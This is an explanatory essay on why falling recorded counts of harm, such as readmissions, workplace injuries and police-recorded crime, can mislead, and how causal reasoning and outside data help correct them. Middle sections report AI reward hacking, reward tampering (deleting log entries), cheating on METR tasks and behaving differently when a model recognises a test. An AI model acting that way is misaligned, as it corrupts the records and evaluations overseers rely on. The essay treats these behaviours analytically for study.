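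Neither design can show that the policy caused or prevented deaths, because both compare one period with another without a group of patients unaffected by the policy. The evidence for extra deaths is weak for pneumonia and somewhat better for heart failure, where a small increase remains possible. Readmissions are also a poor guide to deaths. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that, relative to earlier trends, deaths after heart attacks fell more among Black patients than among white patients in the same hospitals, although readmissions followed similar paths in both groups.

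### What a readmission model would learn

Suppose a hospital group trains a model on these claims to decide which patients should get a visit from a nurse after going home. The label is 1 if Medicare's records show a readmission within 30 days, and 0 otherwise. At first, 320 of every 1,000 patients come back: 220 for a full admission, 20 for observation and 80 for an emergency visit. Some years later, 320 still come back, but 200 are admitted, 30 are kept for observation and 90 have an emergency visit. Only the full admissions are labeled 1, so the retrained model's average estimate drops from 22% to 20%, and fewer patients pass the cutoff for a nurse's visit.

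The features changed as well. A woman with 14 illnesses has nine of them on her claim in 2010 and all 14 in 2011. A model fitted to the older claims counts the other five as new illnesses and overestimates her risk. A model fitted to both years, without data on which form the hospital used, will tend to underestimate risk for patients like her in 2010 and overestimate it in 2011.

The worst error is that a patient who dies at home ten days after discharge is labeled 0, the same as one who recovers. In Wadhera and colleagues' 2018 study, the increase in mortality came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted. If a hospital turned away ten people who needed a bed and they died at home, a model trained on the records would rate similar patients as safer than before.

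### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. The usual modern version, written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

That version doesn't explain why a measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

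| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for luck | The hospital with this year's lowest readmission rate usually does worse next year |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only over its ordinary range | Cutting readmissions from 25% to 20% may take better care, but cutting them to 2% would mean refusing sick people |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Drugs suppressed premature heartbeats without preventing deaths |
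| Adversarial | Other people adapt to the measure for their own ends | A hospital keeps a returning patient under observation to avoid a fine |

The regressional variant can occur without bad behaviour. Suppose a hospital's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a hospital scores x points better than average, its expected quality is x × V ÷ (V + E) points better than average, where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, a hospital that scores four points better than average has an expected quality only two points better. The same effect makes the worst-scoring hospitals appear to improve after a fine, and Sabbatini and colleagues cite research suggesting that it accounts for some of the early fall in readmissions.

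About half of the apparent acceleration in the readmission rate's decline came from a new claim form unrelated to the fines, so Goodhart's law does not explain everything that went wrong with the measure. The form would have misled analysts even if no hospital had cared about its score.

### Training against a reward model

For some learned systems, the target is part of the training method. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, each action receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely. If an unwanted kind of behaviour receives higher rewards, training strengthens it, even if nobody intends to exploit the number.

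Developers of chatbots can't ask a person to rate each of the millions of answers that training requires, so they often use a *reward model*, a second learned system that predicts people's ratings. People read pairs of answers and say which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores to the choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

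A one-point lead for answer A over answer B in a reward model's scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point lead to 88%. The model is trained on raters' recorded choices, so if raters tend to prefer long or confident answers, it will give those answers higher scores whether or not they are correct.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained hard to maximise such a score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The researchers used its ratings to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the larger reward model's score rose at first and then fell.

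They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. Two formulas fitted the gain in the true score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

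This example uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, where the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 6 answers gives a true gain of 0.74, and choosing the best of 150 gives the maximum, 1.00. With 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the increase from 150 to 22,000 answers had helped.

The experiment's "true" score came from another model, and later research has changed some of the details. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This almost eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling, and it did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were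 less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, because all the reward models in an ensemble can share the same mistake, in which case even the lowest score is too high.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original doesn't always prevent the problem either. Kwa and colleagues (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that overestimates become rarer only slowly as they get larger, a model can reach a very high reward under such a penalty while being no more useful than the original. The smooth curves of 2022 therefore describe one set of experiments, and another system's curve may peak at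 a different point or not at all.

### Changing the world or changing the reading

A high reward can come from a better state of the world or from interference with the way the reward is calculated. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to tell the two apart. Such a diagram has arrows from each action to the variables it affects, and from those variables to the reward. If a path runs from an action through a variable to the reward, the system may gain by influencing that variable.

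A system that manages the warehouse's machines might earn more reward when the injury log has fewer entries. It could earn that reward by fitting a guard to a machine, which would prevent injuries and so reduce the number logged. It could also change the log without preventing any injuries, for instance by deleting entries. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input of the reward function. The system could also rewrite the reward function itself so that crushed fingers no longer count.

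All three actions raise the reward, so the reward alone can't distinguish them. If the diagram's arrows are correct, it can show how the actions differ and which remedy might work. A system that evaluates every plan with its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, since the present one still counts crushed fingers. But deleting entries would still raise the reward, because the present function uses the log. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on an estimate of the injuries themselves, from a source that the system can't alter.

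The diagrams show where an incentive exists, not whether a trained system will act on it. The system may never discover how to edit the log, or may lack access to it. The readmission programme had similar paths to the recorded rate. Better care after discharge changes the rate by improving patients' health, while an observation stay changes it even if their health stays the same.

### Test results as outcome data

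Developers also judge AI systems by records, such as the number of tasks solved or rules broken in a test. Cheating can make these records ambiguous. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

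Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if the tester accepts them. The first rule puts these tasks beyond the model's horizon, and the other two put them within it. None of the rules is simply correct. Treating every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. For someone deciding whether to trust the model with unsupervised work, the 30 cheats may be the most important result.

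Cheating that nobody notices enters the data as success. Penalising the misconduct that a tester detects can reduce detection more than it reduces misconduct.

Safety tests have a further problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share of cases in which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. They also found that this awareness makes a model less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. A drop in failures during testing is therefore weaker evidence of a drop in ordinary use.

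The size of the distortion depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. As awareness rises from 2% to 20.6%, the failure rate in tests falls from 9.8% to 8.1%, while the rate in ordinary use stays at 10%. Even if awareness prevented every failure, this rise could reduce the recorded rate by only about a fifth.

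The same research reported a much larger improvement from training against covert actions, which cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. Awareness of being tested could explain the whole drop only if the model recognised nearly every test. The researchers could measure awareness only where it appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the model may have recognised more tests than they recorded. They say they can't rule out awareness as part of the explanation.

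## The causal and conceptual knowledge a correction needs

Researchers who showed that a falling number was misleading usually had information beyond the number itself. Ody and colleagues knew when Medicare had changed its claim form, and the researchers studying New York's street trees had duplicate reports about the same tree. A short argument shows why analysts need such outside knowledge, and testing its premises shows where they can get it.

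### Two worlds with the same log

Different amounts of harm can produce the same records. In the warehouse's second year, the 90 entries could come from 200 injuries with 45% logged or from 400 with 22.5% logged. Suppose that injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, and that each one enters the log with probability p. The number of entries then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λp. This mean is 90 whether λ is 200 and p is 0.45 or λ is 400 and p is 0.225, so any given number of entries, such as 80 or 100, is equally likely in both cases.

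Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) explain in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* that the likelihood in such a model is the same for every pair of λ and p values with the same product. The likelihood is the probability of the data under given values of λ and p.

The other premise is that a learner computes its answer from its data, so the same data lead to the same answer. A learner's assumptions can still favour one world. The inspectorate's model, for example, counts every worker without an entry as unhurt, so it concludes that injuries halved. It reaches that conclusion in both worlds, including the one in which injuries did not halve.

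More data of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the two worlds. Ten more years of logs would give a more precise estimate of λp, but λp is the same in both worlds.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the world by a *structural causal model*, a set of mechanisms that produce each variable from its causes and from random influences. It proves that neural networks of a suitable kind can represent any such model perfectly. But for almost every model, other networks fit the observational data just as perfectly and give different answers about what would happen if somebody intervened. Training a larger network on the same data therefore can't determine which answers are right.

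The theorem doesn't establish how far the answers differ. It also concerns networks trained without causal assumptions. Xia and colleagues supply an algorithm that takes a causal diagram as well as data and works out whether an effect is *identifiable*, meaning that the diagram and data together determine it.

### What can break the tie

The premise about identical records is the easier one to challenge, because analysts often have more than a yearly count. Even yearly counts could distinguish the two cases if the true number of injuries never varied. The variance of the recorded counts would be 49.5 (200 × 0.45 × 0.55) if exactly 200 injuries happened every year and 69.8 if exactly 400 did, so enough years of logs would reveal which was true. But nobody could know from the log alone that the true number never varies.

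Extra variables can also help distinguish fewer events from less reporting. Duplicate reports do this if residents report independently of one another. Other variables help if they affect either the events or the reporting, but not both. Stoner and colleagues used this idea to correct tuberculosis counts in 557 regions of Brazil. They used unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the share of indigenous people to explain how many people fell ill, and the share of patients who began treatment within a day to explain how many cases the authorities heard about.

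The researchers had to choose that division themselves, because fitting the model doesn't show whether a variable affects the illness or its reporting. Unemployment could plausibly affect both. Even a correct division doesn't determine the average reporting rate, so they also had to supply a plausible range for it. The World Health Organization had separately estimated that Brazil detected between 84% and 91% of its cases in those years.

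Changes in counts over time give limited help in estimating how many cases are missing, even in an epidemic, where this week's infections cause next week's. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with very different reporting probabilities can fit the same series practically equally well. A sudden jump is more informative. When the number of diagnoses on Medicare claims rose sharply within two months, a new form was a much better explanation than a wave of chronic disease. That inference assumes that illness changes slowly. The same assumption would be unsafe in a warehouse that had just replaced its machines, because the injury rate could change suddenly too.

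Background knowledge can make a correction work very well when that knowledge is right. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tests a correction on diabetes visits, for which the true totals were available. The researchers fitted the corrected model to inpatient visits only, with some prior information to make up for the rest. It scored 749 on AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, compared with 450 for a model fitted to the true totals and 37,400 for a model that ignored the missing visits.

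Background knowledge can also decide the answer almost by itself. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) studied 1,973 American colleges, where reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. Either more assaults happened or more students reported them. Bradshaw and Blei used national crime statistics as a "tiebreaker" and concluded that reporting rates had increased.

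Their starting assumptions favour that conclusion because they allow a college's reporting probability to vary by roughly 40% from year to year, but its assault rate by only about 10%. The model will therefore attribute most of a rise in reports to changes in reporting probability. The national survey behind the tiebreaker is also shaky. Its estimate for people aged 18 to 20 went from 1.2 assaults per 1,000 in 2014 to 10.1 in 2018, and the government marks the 2014 figure as unreliable. Taken at face value, the estimates are evidence that assaults increased, though people may also have become more willing to disclose them in the survey. Bradshaw and Blei checked their model against held-back reports, but any other pair of reporting and assault rates with the same product would also have passed that check.

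### A diagram from danger to record

A causal diagram has an arrow from one thing to another if changing the first could change the second. In the warehouse's diagram, danger, exposure and treatment (any care or precaution) each have an arrow to the event, an injury. The event and reporting each have an arrow to the record. Reporting here covers both the worker's decision to speak up and the clerk's choice of heading.

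If there were no other arrows, each part could change without affecting the rest. Real workplaces usually need some of these as well:

| Extra arrow | Example | Mistake if the analyst leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to treatment | The company puts supervisors at its worst machines | Supervision looks useless |
| Danger to exposure | Workers avoid a machine that has maimed somebody | The danger seems to have fallen |
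| Treatment to reporting | Supervisors see accidents and log them | Removing supervisors looks harmless |
| Event to reporting | Workers report deep cuts but not scratches | A guard that makes cuts shallower seems to prevent them |
| Record to later treatment | Inspectors stop visiting firms with few entries | A firm that hides injuries seems not to need visits |

An analyst who only wants to know how many injuries happened doesn't need to know why the injuries changed. She needs to know the arrows into the record and into reporting, because they determine what share of injuries the log contains. To find out whether the danger fell, she also needs to know the arrows into the event and whether danger affects treatment or exposure.

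The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that a causal diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Leaving out the arrow from treatment to reporting means assuming that supervisors have no effect on what workers report. A diagram also doesn't show how large each effect is, so an analyst who knows that supervisors increase reporting still has to find out by how much.

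### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what one observation reveals about another, written P(y | x). A shop's sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if someone acted, written P(y | do(x)). Sales data alone can't show what would happen if the shop doubled its price, because customers may have had different reasons for buying when the price was high in the past. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as what a man with two years of college would earn if he had finished his degree.

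A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but not the other way round. Pearl writes that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) adds that each step from associations to interventions to counterfactuals requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

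Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a randomised trial shows that a guard cuts the yearly risk of injury from 8% to 4%. A worker without a guard loses a finger and asks whether a guard would have saved it. If guards never cause injuries, they would have prevented half of the injuries among workers without one, so the chance that a guard would have saved the finger is 50%. But the trial would give the same result if guards prevented all of those injuries and injured another 4% of workers who would otherwise have been unhurt. The chance could therefore be anything from 50% to 100%.

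A model trained on the injury log estimates P(record | features), which is an association. A safety manager deciding whether to cut supervisors needs P(event | do(action), features), the probability of an injury if she takes that action. This second probability covers injuries whether or not they are recorded, and it conditions on taking an action rather than only on observed features. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) uses nearly the same notation for the intervention level.

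Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other. If a doctor examined every worker, the company could estimate P(event | features), but it still wouldn't know what would happen without supervisors. Experiments alone aren't enough either. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, which learn by trying actions and observing the rewards, at the level of intervention. But a bandit rewarded for a short injury log would learn P(record | do(action)), and closing the office where workers report injuries might earn the highest reward.

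### Predicting the effect of an action

Suppose half of the warehouse's 10,000 workers used old machines in the first year and the other half used new ones. The company had enough supervisors for only half of the old machines, and it put none at the new ones.

| Workers | Number | Injury rate | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines, supervised | 2,500 | 4% | 100 |
| Old machines, unsupervised | 2,500 | 8% | 200 |
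| New machines, unsupervised | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

Supervision halves the risk of injury at old machines, but supervised and unsupervised workers have the same overall injury rate of 4% (300 injuries among 7,500 unsupervised workers). Supervision looks useless in the overall rates because the supervisors work where the danger is greatest.

To correct this, an analyst can calculate the risk without supervision for each type of machine, then average the results using each type's share of the whole workforce:

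P(injury | do(no supervision)) = 8% × 0.5 + 2% × 0.5 = 5%

Removing the supervisors would therefore raise the number of injuries from 400 to 500. This calculation uses Pearl's adjustment formula for a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. He notes that the simple diagram behind the formula has no testable implications, so the data can neither support nor refute it. The 5% answer depends entirely on whether the diagram is right.

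It also depends on three assumptions. One is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If the company had its supervisors watch trainees, who have more accidents, and the data didn't show who was a trainee, comparing 4% with 8% would understate how much supervision helps.

*Overlap* is another name for positivity, which fails when a court never releases defendants with a certain kind of file. In the warehouse, both types of machine have unsupervised workers, so the analyst can estimate what would happen if all the supervisors left. She can't estimate what would happen if the company supervised everybody, because nobody at a new machine has ever had a supervisor.

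*Consistency* means that people who received a treatment in the data had the same outcomes they would have had if somebody had assigned them that treatment. The treatment's label must therefore mean the same thing in the data and in the plan. In the data, an "unsupervised" worker may have a supervisor ten metres away who would hear a shout. If every supervisor left, "unsupervised" would describe a more dangerous situation, and the injury rate could exceed 5%.

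Van Geloven and colleagues say that medical researchers making such predictions should define the patients for whom every treatment option is open, use features measured before the decision, and start following patients at the moment of the decision. Researchers also need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and what influenced the choice of treatment. A doctor using the finished model doesn't need to enter all of that information, because the variables that control for confounding can differ from the ones the model uses to predict.

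Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so researchers don't need to measure confounders at the start of treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, and confounding can return if people stop taking their drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues mention combining trials with observational data as one way to cover a wider population.

All of this assumes that the data show who was hurt. Suppose instead that the analyst has only the log, which includes 72% of injuries to supervised workers and 36% of injuries to unsupervised workers. The log then has 180 entries. Among workers at old machines, 2.88% have an entry whether they are supervised (4% × 0.72) or not (8% × 0.36). An analyst who adjusted correctly for the type of machine would still conclude that supervision has no effect. If the company removed its supervisors, 500 workers would be hurt, but the log would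 again have 180 entries because it would include only 36% of the injuries.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) proposes a model for this situation, in which the rates of false and missing labels can differ between treatments. It assumes that, for a given treatment, those rates don't depend on a person's features. This assumption would fail if, for example, agency workers were less willing than permanent staff to report injuries.

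### A framework for proxy labels

Guerdan and colleagues combine the problems of recording and of treatment in one diagram. X stands for the features a model can use, and Z for information that past decision-makers had but the model lacks. D is the decision, Y* is the outcome that matters, and Y is the label used in its place.

Their five sources of error correspond to parts of this diagram. *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between Y* and Y. *Intervention effects* arise because D changes the outcome, as when a supervisor prevents an injury. *Selective labels* are the gaps that D leaves in Y, as when a court jails a defendant. *Selection bias* arises when X or Z influenced who received which decision, and *confounding* arises when Z influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues warn that standard causal methods can't fully correct for intervention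 effects and selective labels when there is confounding.

The framework also shows which risk to estimate for a given decision. An organisation offering help, such as tutoring, needs to know how people would do without it, while one offering an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, needs to know how they would do with it. A model that doesn't account for the effect of past help will underestimate the risk for the high-risk people who benefit most from that help, as probably happened with the asthma patients.

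The data don't contain the target Y*, so every method has to assume something about the measurement model, which links Y* to the label Y. Several methods for combining human and machine decisions assume that the label equals the target. Latent class analysis, which social scientists use to infer a hidden category from several imperfect indicators, assumes that the indicators are independent of one another within each category.

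Most experiments have avoided these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of how people make decisions with AI. In 66 of them, the task assumed that the label was correct, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. Findings from such tasks, which include counting jelly beans in a picture, may not apply in a hospital or a court.

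The framework covers a single round of decisions, so it can't represent patrols that produce the data for the next patrols. It also doesn't represent exposure separately, and it combines everything from a worker's fear of her supervisor to a clerk's coding error in one measurement model. The six-part diagram is more useful for interpreting a fall in records because its parts are the things that might have changed.

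### How far reporting would have to fall

Often nobody can estimate the recording probability precisely, but an analyst can still work out how much it would have to change to account for the whole fall. Let H₁ and H₂ be the harm in two periods, and q₁ and q₂ the recording probabilities. The records in each period equal H × q. If records fall to a fraction r of their old level, then

H₂ ÷ H₁ = r ÷ (q₂ ÷ q₁)

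This is less than 1, meaning that harm fell, only if the new recording probability q₂ is greater than r × q₁. In the warehouse, r is one half, so injuries fell only if the recording probability stayed above half its old value. In Florida, child-abuse allegations were 27% below the expected number when schools closed, so maltreatment was lower than expected only if the chance of a case producing an allegation stayed above 73% of its usual level. Applying this rule requires only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can help even when neither is known.

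Bounds are more informative if the analyst knows something about the level of the recording probability. Suppose she is sure only that it was between 20% and 60% in each year. The first year's 180 entries then imply between 300 and 900 injuries, and the second year's 90 entries imply between 150 and 450. Injuries may have fallen by as much as five-sixths, from 900 to 150, or risen by as much as half, from 300 to 450.

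Each row of this table adds one assumption to that range.

| Added assumption | Largest fall in injuries | Other end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | A 50% rise |
| Recording didn't improve | 50% | A 50% rise |
| Recording didn't get worse | 83% | A 50% fall |
| Recording changed by at most a fifth, up or down | 58% | A 38% fall |
| A survey puts the second year's probability between 40% and 50% | 80% | A 25% fall |

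A plausible assumption may not help much. If the company had started paying a bonus for months without injuries, the analyst could reasonably assume that recording didn't improve, but she still wouldn't know whether injuries rose or fell. With the survey, she can tell which happened, even though it covers only one year. Any evidence that the probability of an injury being recorded was above 30% in the second year would be enough, because 30% is half of the highest possible value for the first year.

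Economists used the same approach early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when few people had taken a test. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) bounds infection prevalence by assuming only the direction of selection into testing, for instance that infected people were more likely than others to take a test. That was enough to rule out the suggestion, made by some people at the time, that the fatality rate was as low as that of flu. Limiting the amount of selection made the bounds much tighter, but "at the cost of reduced credibility".

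Bounds can also show which unknown is worth measuring. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) reports that its results changed little under different reasonable assumptions about how often tests missed an infection. For the infection rate itself, *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) recommends random testing over stronger assumptions. In the warehouse, this would mean asking a random sample of workers whether they had been hurt.

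### Choices that no diagram can make

Pearl describes causal inference as an engine that takes in assumptions, a question and data. It returns an estimate, or reports failure if the assumptions and data don't determine one. Causal knowledge goes into the assumptions, but people also need conceptual knowledge to choose the question and to know what the data mean.

People first have to decide what counts as harm. The warehouse that slowed its machines had 200 fewer machine injuries but 250 more strained backs. Harm rose if the two are equally bad, and fell if a machine injury is more than 1.25 times as bad as a strained back. Even complete data and a correct diagram wouldn't show how to weigh the two injuries against each other.

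An institution may not have a single aim. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on prediction and intervention, discuss research on how American housing agencies decide who gets vouchers. The agencies' priority categories reflected a loose mix of aims, including local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about who deserves help. A developer who trained a model on one outcome would be choosing between those aims, perhaps without realising it.

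People also have to decide whether they care about realised harm or danger. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a child-welfare agency decide which calls to investigate, wanted to estimate the risk of maltreatment before the county stepped in. But to plan how many foster homes it needs, the county would have to know what happens after it steps in. Both quantities come from the same diagram, but a model that is right about one can be badly wrong about the other.

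Finally, analysts have to know how the institution makes its records. Bradshaw and Blei left out colleges without student housing because students there would have little reason to report an assault to the college. A count of zero at such a college is almost no evidence that assaults were rare. Even among the colleges they kept, 42% of the yearly counts were zero, including some at colleges with as many as 36,000 students. An analyst who knows where students go for help can add an arrow for it to her causal diagram. If she doesn't know, nothing in the diagram will show that the arrow is missing, and the data may fit just as well without it.

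We need the same knowledge to judge whether a change in the count is good or bad. Bradshaw and Blei point out that a rise in reported assaults may mean more students know about the support their college offers. If a college rated its deans by a model that treats every report as a sign of danger, a dean who persuaded more victims to come forward would get a worse score.

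## Testing whether a recorded fall is real

An analyst who doesn't know exactly how an institution makes its records can still look for evidence that would differ depending on whether harm or recording fell. Most ways of doing this need little mathematics, and each can mislead.

### Police records and the crime survey

The most direct test compares the records with a source that doesn't depend on the same people reporting. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes both the number of crimes recorded by the police and the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police.

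Police-recorded crime has risen, while crime estimated from the survey has fallen. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, excluding fraud and computer misuse. The survey, which includes both, shows 14% less crime in the year to March 2026 than in the year to March 2017.

The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains that the survey also asks victims whether they reported the crime. An analyst can therefore separate crimes that victims didn't report from crimes that they reported but the police didn't record. If the survey implies that victims reported 100 crimes, and the police recorded 70 crimes of the same kinds, then about 30 reported crimes went unrecorded.

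For *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, checked whether officers had recorded a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes. Officers had failed to record 19%, equivalent to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Of 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record, 664 were wrong. The inspectors found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation and mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Some forces, though, accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past.

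The statistics regulator withdrew the police figures' accreditation in 2014, after a separate assessment. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* for the year to June 2026 still presents them as official statistics without accreditation. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of 2021 and 2022.

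Before the inspectors had finished, the UK government warned that better recording might raise the count without any rise in crime. Although the government had an interest in low crime, its prediction is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards. In *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024), ONS later compared the survey with police records for the crimes both cover. ONS attributes their divergence between 2015 and 2019 to better recording, mostly of violence. When it excluded violence, the two trends were similar.

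But the measured improvement in recording can't explain the whole rise in police figures. Raising the recording rate from 80.5% to 92.4% would increase 3.6 million recorded crimes to about 4.1 million, but the police figure rose to 5.2 million. The inspectors may have underestimated the earlier losses, because they looked only where they expected to find crimes. From 2017 to 2023, forces also had to record two crimes under the rules in some cases involving harassment or stalking.

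The survey leaves out businesses, children under 16 and people in prisons or care homes, and it underestimates domestic violence because victims may not tell an interviewer. Only 48% of the people selected took part in the year to March 2026, though ONS found that the low response had little effect on its estimates. Changes to the questions can also create false trends. The test is least reliable when victims hide the same crimes from both the police and the interviewer, because both sources could then show a fall that never happened.

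### Hospital injuries and a child welfare score

A second source can also test how a model ranks people. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for example, predicts whether the child-welfare agency will remove a child from home. A model trained on past removals might learn only the agency's habits. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore compared such risk scores with injury records from a Pittsburgh children's hospital. Children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores.

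Doctors and nurses made those records, so the result is evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's own decisions. But an injury isn't proof of abuse, and the two sources aren't fully independent. Hospital staff must report suspected abuse, and an injury can start the case that ends in a child's removal.

Virginia Eubanks had already objected in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that the tool relies on records from public services, which poor families use more than rich ones. The hospital check only partly answers her objection, because poor children may get hurt more often due to bad housing or busy roads, so a score that mainly measured poverty could still pass. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 paper by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, criticizes inputs such as whether a parent has ever been in jail, which count against a family permanently. Injury data can't show whether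 that is fair, or whether using the tool protects any children.

### Severe events and mild ones

The police rarely overlook a killing, even though they can easily fail to record a shove. If harm has really fallen, severe events should usually fall along with mild ones. Suppose that the warehouse's 180 logged injuries in the first year included 20 amputations and broken bones, and that the 90 in the second year included 19. If every kind of injury had halved and recording hadn't changed, at least 19 of the 39 severe injuries would occur in the second year only about 3% of the time. A drop in the reporting of minor injuries is a better explanation.

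Recent figures for knife crime in England and Wales pass this test. The ONS reports that in the year to March 2026, police-recorded knife offences fell by 8%, homicides by 7%, and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object by 5%. Doctors decide who is admitted, so a change in police recording can't explain the fall in admissions. In The Independent's *Homicides at lowest level for more than 40 years as knife* (2026), an ONS official made the same comparison for an earlier period.

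The hardest events to hide are also the rarest, so their trends are noisy. Homicides fell from 539 to 499. If killings happen independently and the underlying rate stays the same, the count would still rise or fall by at least 40 about one year in five. The 5% fall in hospital admissions is less likely to be chance because there are more than 3,000 admissions a year.

The comparison assumes that the ratio of severe to mild harm stays the same, but better surgery can turn killings into assaults, and a guard on a machine can turn amputations into cuts. The definitions of the categories can also change. The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026) reports that recorded robberies of businesses rose by 91%, to 29,669. The main reason was that, from April 2025, forces had instructions to count a shop theft as a robbery if the thief used or threatened violence.

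In the same year, recorded shoplifting fell by 4%, from 530,324 to 507,086. The extra robberies number about 14,100, or 61% of that fall. If all of them would have counted as shoplifting under the old practice, the fall shrinks from 4% to 1.7%. Someone who compared the rise in robbery with the fall in shoplifting, without accounting for the change in practice, might conclude that thieves were becoming fewer but more violent.

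### Splitting the fall by reporter

A real fall in harm should reduce reports from everyone who reports it, while a fall caused by one group no longer reporting should come mostly from that group, as it did with school staff when Florida's schools closed. Suppose workers told supervisors about 100 of the warehouse's first-year injuries and the company nurse logged the other 80. In the second year, workers reported 15 and the nurse logged 75. The nurse's count fell by 6% and the workers' by 85%, so the analyst should ask why workers reported so many fewer injuries to their supervisors.

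The test assumes that both channels receive similar kinds of harm. If the nurse sees only deep cuts and the company has eliminated shallow ones, the same split could reflect a real improvement. Similarly, closing a school may end some bullying and also remove the teachers who would have reported it. Splitting by reporter can also miss a change that affects all reporters equally, such as a bonus for months without injuries that stops both the workers and the nurse from reporting them.

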